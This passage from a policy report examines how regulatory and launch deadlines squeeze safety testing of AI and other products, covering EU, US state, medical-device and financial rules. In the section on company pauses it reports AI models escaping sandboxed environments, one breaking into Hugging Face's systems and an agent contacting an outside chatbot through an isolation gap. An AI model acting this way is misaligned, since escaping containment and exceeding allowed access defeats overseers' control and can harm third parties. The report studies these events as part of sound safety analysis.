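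Industry lobbied against an earlier draft of the code that expected companies to give outside evaluators sufficient time, engineering help and computing power, which companies saw as going far beyond normal practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that the final code goes well beyond current practice, but regards this as an improvement.

The regulator can check how a model was tested as well as whether a report exists. Signatories must include all the test results needed to understand the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must also describe the access and resources the testers received. If the AI Office reads these reports closely, a company would find it harder to pass off a hurried test as a good one.

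For the first year, though, the AI Office could do little about a bad report, because the Commission couldn't demand information, require access to a model, order a recall or impose a fine until 2 August 2026.

Deadlines may have squeezed the regulator too. In a July 2025 statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that AI Office staff constantly had urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. They supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They expected only 5 to 15 companies to have these extra duties if the Commission kept the definition narrow. With so few companies, a unit of that size could examine every major release, whereas HIPAA's auditors could check only a small sample of health organisations.

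### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

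New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required companies to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days.

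Neither state sets a minimum time for testing. Both rely mainly on publication, so a company can comply by following its own framework, even a weak one. The EU code requires more before a release, because signatories must use the best available test methods even if their own frameworks would permit easier ones.

These laws have already led to at least one new document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU code. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. Keeping two documents could be a sign of symbolic compliance, with one for regulators and another for engineers. It could equally be a sensible way to deal with laws that define catastrophic risk differently. Without knowing who wrote the new framework, we can't tell whether it took time away from testing.

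### Companies that moved their own dates

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on new models for safety reasons. In July, an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the break-in and to early signs that Astra might reach the framework's top level of danger for cyberattacks.

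A second pause followed in September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that an agent in training had used a gap in its isolation to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It investigated the cause and added two independent barriers. This was substantive work, but OpenAI did not test those models during the 11 days.

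The clearest case of a company moving a launch came during this pause. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. It announced the delay a day before its annual developer conference, where it would presumably have liked to show a new model.

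Fear of regulators may have contributed to the pauses. The Commission gained its enforcement powers 16 days before OpenAI announced the first pause, and AI executives were due at the White House the day after the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. But the break-in and the second escape explain the timing better, since each pause came soon after OpenAI found a specific fault.

OpenAI has since made its schedule depend more on evidence. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of frontier training.

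A rule that stops staff from resuming training until a document is complete removes the calendar deadline, but it still gives them a reason to finish quickly and decide that the document is complete. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case was approved while many hazards remained open. OpenAI's review will protect people only if the reviewers are willing to hold up a model that their colleagues want to launch.

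Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acted without such an incident. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely, but he opposes stopping altogether.

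One reader of that post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and had plenty of later-stage work to do anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this without seeing the original schedule.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, calculates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's researchers continue their other work in the meantime. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

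These estimates measure how much later dangerous models will arrive, not how well anyone will test them. Six weeks spent on security could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. But delaying the start of training doesn't lengthen the time between the end of training and the launch unless Anthropic also moves the launch. The company's other measures could do more for testing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has paused model launches and given outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

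### When a launch date cuts testing short

A hypothetical developer with worldwide revenue of €10 billion a year has scheduled three weeks of tests before its next launch, and its testers want three more. Each extra week would cost the company €40 million in customers lost to a rival, or €120 million for all three. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, here €300 million, for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, but none could be imposed before August 2026. If the company expects a 20% chance of the full fine for inadequate testing, the expected penalty is €60 million, which is less than the cost of delay, so it launches on schedule. It would do better to wait if the chance were above 40%.

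If the law already applied at launch, changing its start date wouldn't give these testers more time. The company would face the same choice with each later model. The CV company, by contrast, had to comply for the first time by a fixed date and could run out of time to prepare.

Legal paperwork can still reduce testing if the company refuses to move its launch. Suppose the testers also have to write the report for the AI Office, which takes one of their three weeks and leaves two for tests. The law creates the extra work, but the work competes with testing because the launch date is fixed. Under the EU code, the developer could write most of the report after the launch and keep nearly all of the three weeks for testing.

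The example leaves out the harm an unsafe model could do to the company itself. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and closer government scrutiny, and a company that expects these consequences may delay a release even if it thinks a fine is unlikely. The pauses of 2026 suggest that such harm can outweigh the gains from launching on time, at least after something has gone wrong.

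A company will also find it easier to wait if its rivals wait too. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers, but agreement looked difficult. Amodei wants the law to require testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. If every developer had to allow the same minimum time for these tests, cautious developers would lose less by waiting.

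Testing of frontier models is usually limited by the launch date rather than a legal deadline. The case for this would be stronger if companies published the date testers received the final version of each model, along with its release date. Researchers could then check whether the time between the two dates shrinks when a competitor is about to launch, and whether it has grown since the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

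## How can deadlines be designed to reduce risk?

The best design for a deadline depends on what is preventing safety testing, which may be a lack of time, incentives, agreed methods or assessors.

The table lists nine ways to design a deadline. "In use" means only that some law or regulator applies the idea. Figures on results exist for few of these designs, and none include a good comparison group.

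| Design | Main problem it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start date tied to standards | No agreed test | Proposed for the AI Act and rejected |
| Extension for firms that meet interim steps | Too few assessors, too little time | In use for EU medical devices, with figures |
| Different dates by risk or size | Too few assessors, too little time | In use for HIPAA, medical devices and the AI Act |
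| Minimum period for testing | Too little time | In use for attack exercises at EU financial firms |
| Test results and fixes as the thing due | Too little incentive | Partly in use |
| Credit for practices kept up over time | Too little incentive | In use for US health data, with one known case |
| Recurring tests | Too little incentive | In use at EU financial firms since 2025 |
| Spreading decisions out, or reviewing rushed ones again | Too little time for reviewers | Proposal only |
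| Skilled inspections after the date | Too little incentive | Inspections in use, but few that judge tests |

### Starting when the standards are ready

The Commission's rejected plan for the AI Act would have started the high-risk duties only after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The duties would have applied six months after that confirmation for listed uses, such as hiring, and 12 months after it for other high-risk uses.

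Tying the date to the standards gives companies time to work with a finished test method before they have to use it. If the bias standard comes out in September 2027, a deadline six months later would give the CV company until March 2028. The plan's latest date of 2 December 2027 would have left it about three months.

Without a latest start date, the duties might never take effect. Industry experts help write European standards, and a company that gains from delay could keep objecting to the drafts. Companies could also lobby the Commission to withhold its confirmation. Even companies that wanted to comply would struggle to plan, since they can't book outside testers for an unknown date.

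A compromise would be to delay only the duties that depend on a standard. Work that needs no standard, such as listing possible harms and staging attacks, could start on a fixed date, and bias comparisons could start six months after the bias standard comes out. This idea is untested, and it would give providers two dates to track.

### Extensions with conditions

The EU has tried a conditional extension on a large scale. Its Medical Device Regulation replaced older, looser rules in May 2021, but devices with certificates under the old rules could stay on sale until 26 May 2024. By early 2023, there were too few notified bodies to assess them all in time, many manufacturers weren't ready, and hospitals faced shortages. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2023) therefore gave manufacturers several more years, provided they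 took certain steps along the way.

| Date | What the manufacturer needed by then |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2024 | A quality management system that met the new rules, and a formal application to a notified body |
| 26 September 2024 | A signed agreement with the notified body |
| 31 December 2027 | A new certificate, for the highest-risk devices and most other higher-risk implants |
| 31 December 2028 | A new certificate, for most other devices in the scheme |

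Throughout this period, the device must meet the old rules and not pose an unacceptable risk. Its design and purpose can't change significantly. The new rules on monitoring devices after sale and reporting incidents already apply.

The first interim date made manufacturers act. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) regularly surveyed the notified bodies. The total number of applications to these bodies rose by 2,944 in May and June 2024, but by only 818 in the following two months. Without the interim date, many manufacturers would probably have applied much later.

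But a manufacturer could meet this condition by submitting a form, whether or not it had tested anything. In June 2024, 23 of 49 notified bodies reported that fewer than a quarter of their applications were complete on arrival, compared with 13 of 39 the previous October. Some manufacturers may have submitted incomplete applications to qualify for the extension. The evidence for this is weak, because the proportion was higher in March 2023, at 21 of 38. By February 2026, it had fallen to 15 of 52.

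At that point the notified bodies had received 32,898 applications and issued 18,010 certificates. These figures don't give a success rate, because the first includes refused applications and requests to change existing certificates, and one application can lead to several certificates. Most notified bodies took between 13 and 18 months to certify a quality management system, and often longer if they also had to certify the product. More assessors would shorten only part of this time. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of 2025 results, reports that the work was with the manufacturer for 58% of the time on average.

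The shortage of assessors then became a surplus. According to Team-NB (2026), the notified bodies' trade association, its members cut their assessment staff by 8% in 2025 and their outside contractors by 21%, because manufacturers had suspended applications and postponed ongoing assessments. New applications for devices that use AI fell by half. Team-NB expects the decline to last until legislators vote on another reform of the device rules, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has largely kept the proposal.

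Team-NB has reasons to stress the damage, since its members earn their money from assessments and it objects to proposed discounts for small manufacturers. Its explanation is still plausible, because manufacturers expecting easier rules have the same reason to wait as American firms had during the repeated delays to the Red Flags Rule. Training an assessor takes 12 to 18 months, so the shortage could return if manufacturers all come back shortly before the end of 2027.

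The extension kept devices on sale and produced a large number of applications, but it may not have led to much more testing. A test plan or a first set of results would be a better interim step than an application, because producing either takes real work. The AI Act's exemption for products already on sale requires no interim step. Legislators could make the exemption lapse after a year unless the provider submits test results.

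### Different dates for different firms

Staggered deadlines can relieve a shortage of assessors. Suppose assessors can check ten products a month and 120 products need checking. If every manufacturer applies in the last three months before a single deadline, the assessors will finish only 30. With four deadlines three months apart, and 30 products due at each, they can check all 120.

The medical-device extension staggers its final dates by risk, with the most dangerous devices due first. This protects patients soonest where the risk is greatest, but gives the least time to manufacturers with the hardest tests. HIPAA staggered its dates by firm size, which makes sense for firms with few staff, but a small firm's product can still affect many people. For example, a firm of five can sell software that sorts a million CVs.

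There is little evidence on whether staggering deadlines improves tests. HIPAA's business associates came under the Security Rule years after hospitals and did about as badly in the audits. Dong and colleagues' study of auditors suggests that staggering also protects the later group less than it seems to if the two groups share assessors.

A firm can game staggered deadlines by claiming to belong in a later group. About one in six of the reasons that notified bodies gave the Austrian institute for refusing device applications was that the manufacturer had misclassified the product. Many of these misclassifications were probably honest mistakes, but if lower-risk products have a later deadline, a manufacturer gains time by classifying a product's risk too low.

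### A minimum time for testing

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires selected firms to undergo "threat-led penetration tests", in which specialists imitate real criminals and try to break into the firm's live systems. DORA's detailed rules require the attack phase to last at least 12 weeks, so a firm can't meet the requirement with a test of a few days.

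A minimum testing period is most useful where competitors pressure each other to move quickly, as developers of frontier AI models do. If all of them must allow six weeks for testing, none can get ahead by cutting it to three.

A six-week testing period can include very little testing. A company might give testers an early version of a model and then change it the day before launch, or hire one tester where it needs ten. A regulator could count only the days on which a suitable team had the final version, and restart the count after a major change. But then a company that found a fault in week five would lose five weeks by fixing it. For smaller fixes, it would be better to require companies to retest only what the change could have affected.

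The right length also depends on the product. Six weeks would be far too long for a corrected spelling mistake and perhaps too short for a model with an unfamiliar ability. DORA can use a single minimum because all its exercises are roughly alike.

### Making results and fixes the thing that is due

Inspectors usually ask for a file, but they could instead ask for the test plan, the raw results, a list of faults, a record of what the engineers changed, and the retest results. If a firm had run no test, an inspector could then see that these records were missing.

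Parts of this design are already in use. The EU code for general-purpose models calls for random samples of a model's inputs and outputs. After a DORA exercise, the firm must give its supervisor a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the weaknesses. Nobody has yet shown that firms with these duties test better than firms that submit an ordinary file.

The obvious way to cheat is to choose an easy test. If the CV company compares only applicants with identical qualifications and career histories, it won't find out that its software penalises career breaks. It could also fill the list of faults with trivial ones. Requiring companies to report a minimum number of faults would make this worse, because they would save up harmless bugs to report.

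Companies may also avoid looking for faults if a regulator can fine them for what they report. The regulator could adopt a permanent version of the promise HHS made to telehealth providers, protecting firms that find a fault and fix it promptly, and raise the penalty for hiding one. The promise would have to exclude faults that a firm had known about for months, or firms could delay reporting a fault until it suited them and still be protected.

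### Credit for practices kept up over time

A firm can write a year's worth of policies in a month, but it has to start a year ahead to complete a year of monthly system scans. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 116–321* (2021) uses this difference by requiring HHS, when it decides on a HIPAA security penalty, to consider whether the organisation has shown that it had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. These practices come from official cybersecurity guidance, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework. Having them in place can lead to a smaller fine, an early and favourable end to an audit, or milder settlement terms, but HHS can't increase a fine because an organisation lacks them.

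HHS wants evidence that an organisation's security practices are in use. Ferguson (2022), in *Office of Civil Rights Guidance on Recognized Security Practices*, reports that a table matching the organisation's policies to the NIST framework is not enough. An organisation that scans for vulnerabilities should supply sample results, and one that maps its data should supply the map. HHS also expects evidence from the whole organisation, including mobile devices, and records of when each practice began.

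The results so far are meagre. Providence Medical Institute in California appears to be the only organisation known to have received credit. It still faced a $240,000 penalty, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Providence Medical Institute Notice of Proposed Determination* (2024). The credit is also worth little to an organisation that doesn't expect a penalty.

The law may leave a loophole because it doesn't specify whether the 12 months run back from the incident or from the regulator's decision. In the limited sample in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *OCR Enforcement Activity*, an average of 57 months passed between a complaint or breach notice and the announcement of a settlement or penalty. If the 12 months run back from the decision, a hospital could ignore security until a breach, adopt the practices afterwards and still qualify. This would help future patients, but the law would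 have done little to prevent the breach. Counting back from the incident would reward prevention, and a separate, smaller credit could reward later improvement.

### Tests that come round again

A single deadline lets a firm make one big effort and then stop, as some American hospitals may have done once they had qualified for federal money. Recurring tests give firms a reason to maintain their skills and test tools, and should also make each deadline easier to meet, because firms can update last year's test plan instead of writing a new one.

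DORA sets two testing cycles. Most financial firms must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year, using ordinary methods such as vulnerability scans. Firms that supervisors select for attack exercises must do one about every three years, though a supervisor can change the interval. These firms needn't all test in the same month, so they don't all compete for the same few specialists at once.

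A bank might make an exercise easier by leaving out its weakest system or by using its own staff as attackers. DORA therefore requires the supervisor to approve the scope. The largest banks must use outside testers, and other firms that use their own staff must bring in outsiders for at least every third exercise. An outside tester who hopes for repeat business may still be lenient with the client. The first three-year cycle runs until January 2028, so it is too early to say whether the exercises have reduced successful attacks.

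Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, notes that the European Commission has proposed abolishing the fixed five-year cycle for renewing medical-device certificates. This could be sensible if it frees assessors from rechecking products that haven't changed, such as bandages. AI products change much more often, and a model that was safe in January may have had three updates by June. For these products, it may be better to require new tests after significant updates than on fixed dates, while still requiring at least one test a year.

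### Spreading decisions out

Cohen, Gurun and Li propose two remedies for rushed drug approvals that no drug regulator seems to have tried. The first is a limit on how many drugs a regulator can approve in one month, for example twice the average of the previous 11 months. A regulator that approved ten drugs a month from January to November could approve at most 20 in December.

That limit would rarely affect approvals in an ordinary American year. In Cohen and colleagues' data, December accounts for about 15.1% of US approvals and the average other month for 7.7%, so December stays just below twice the average. In their combined sample from Europe and Asia, December's share is 21.1% and the limit would be about 14.4%, so roughly a third of December's approvals would have to wait. The limit would be stricter after a slow year, when the December rush seems to do the most harm. But reviewers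 might respond by rushing in November, and patients would wait for some drugs that were ready.

The other proposal is a "holding tank". Drugs approved just before a holiday or the end of a month or year would get one more evaluation, perhaps in early January, before going on sale. This would catch some mistakes, but it could create a lot of work. About 42% of American approvals fall in the last ten days of a month, so a regulator would have to hire more reviewers or recheck only the most rushed decisions. The first reviewers might also take less care if they knew that someone else would look again.

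Cohen and colleagues describe both ideas as imperfect. A second look seems easier to adapt to AI. A national authority could re-examine a sample of the conformity assessments that companies sign in the last two weeks before a deadline. It could also draw a smaller sample from the rest of the year, so that companies couldn't avoid this by signing earlier.

### Inspectors who can judge a test

Most of these designs depend on someone competent checking the results after the deadline. Otherwise, a firm can meet an interim step or a minimum period with a weak test. Inspection worked quickly for France's cookie rules, but cookie banners are easier to check than safety tests.

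HIPAA's regulator, the HHS Office for Civil Rights, has the harder task of judging risk analyses, and it reviews few of them in advance. Its *Compliance Report to Congress 2024* records no new audits. The office's enforcement initiative on risk analysis does examine the right duty, but often years after a breach. According to the office, the initiative's eighth case concerned a neurology practice that had reported a ransomware attack in December 2020.

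Penalties deter much less when they come late. Suppose a manager values €110 a year from now the same as €100 today. A fine that arrives after 57 months then counts for only about 64% of its amount. In the earlier example with trained inspectors, this delay would cut the value of the safety test from €105,000 to about €67,000, which is less than its €80,000 cost, so the firm would skip the test again.

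Unannounced visits make it harder for companies to appear compliant only for an inspection. Notified bodies carry out such visits at medical-device manufacturers. Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, lists unsatisfactory results from these visits among the reasons notified bodies withdrew 1,090 certificates in 2025. Other reasons included financial trouble and discontinued products. The survey gives no breakdown, so the visits may account for few of the withdrawals.

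An inspector with a day to spend on a company could look for these signs that it evaluated its system and didn't just write a file for the deadline:

- The pass marks have an earlier date than the results.
- Some tests failed, and the engineers' change records show what they did about it.
- The retest used the version that customers are now buying.
- The raw results exist, and the company can repeat one test while the inspector watches.
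- The inventory is accurate. The inspector picks a laptop or a database in the office and finds it on the list.
- The work is spread over months, with no sudden pile of reports in the last fortnight.
- The person who ran the test can explain a surprising result without reading from the file.

No single sign is conclusive. A small firm may honestly have done all its testing in two weeks, and a dishonest one can change dates. A long, consistent record of failed tests, code changes and retests is much harder to fake, and faking it might take more work than doing the tests. Inspectors should also change which signs they check, or consultants will start selling templates with a few realistic failures filled in.

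### Working back from 2 December 2027

The CV company wants to start selling a new hiring system on 2 December 2027, the day the AI Act's duties begin. The table works backwards from that date. The durations are assumptions, but the order follows from Articles 9 and 11 of the Act.

| Finished by | Step | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Complete and sign the file | 4 weeks |
| 4 November | Retest the changed version | 4 weeks |
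| 7 October | Fix the faults | 8 weeks |
| 12 August | Run the tests and report first results | 6 weeks |
| 1 July | Collect CVs and build the test software | 10 weeks |
| 22 April | Write the test plan, with harms, measures and pass marks | 4 weeks |

The company has to start by 25 March 2027, 36 weeks before the sale. The file takes 45 person-weeks, as in the opening example, and five engineers can do only 20 of those in the last four weeks, so they have to write the rest earlier. It would make sense to describe the training data while they collect the test CVs, since both jobs require knowing what the data contain.

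If the company starts on 9 September, 12 weeks before the deadline, it has time to prepare the file and run a hurried test, but not to fix faults and retest. If the test finds a serious fault, the company will most likely describe it as minor. Launching later would be better, and the law allows it, but the company may have promised the product to customers.

Even a company that starts on time can miss the deadline. Suppose the tests in August show that the software marks down people who took time off to raise children, and the repair needs 16 weeks instead of eight. The company would finish on 27 January 2028. If it showed its April test plan and August results, a conditional extension could let it sell the system for eight more weeks under restrictions, perhaps with a recruiter reading every CV that the software ranks low. A competitor with no results in August wouldn't qualify. If the fault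 put lives at risk, the regulator should refuse the extension and make the company wait.

The missing standard could cause a different delay. If the bias standard appears in September and uses a stricter measure, the company can apply it in the October retest because it already has the CVs and the software. But if the system fails that retest, another round of repairs, a further retest and an updated file would take until 24 February 2028. A start date six months after the standard's publication, with no earlier cut-off, would leave just enough time. An ordinary fixed date would leave enough time only if the standard came out by early summer.

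Now suppose the company has plenty of engineers but expects inspectors to check only that the file exists. An extension or a later start date wouldn't help, because the company could already follow the whole timetable and chooses not to. It needs to expect that someone will ask for the August results and be able to tell whether the test was hard enough. The most useful designs here are setting a deadline for the results and sending a skilled inspector soon after the launch. A yearly retest would also help if the inspectors came back.

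Legislators would also have to narrow the exemption for older products, or this company could avoid the entire timetable by launching a day earlier.
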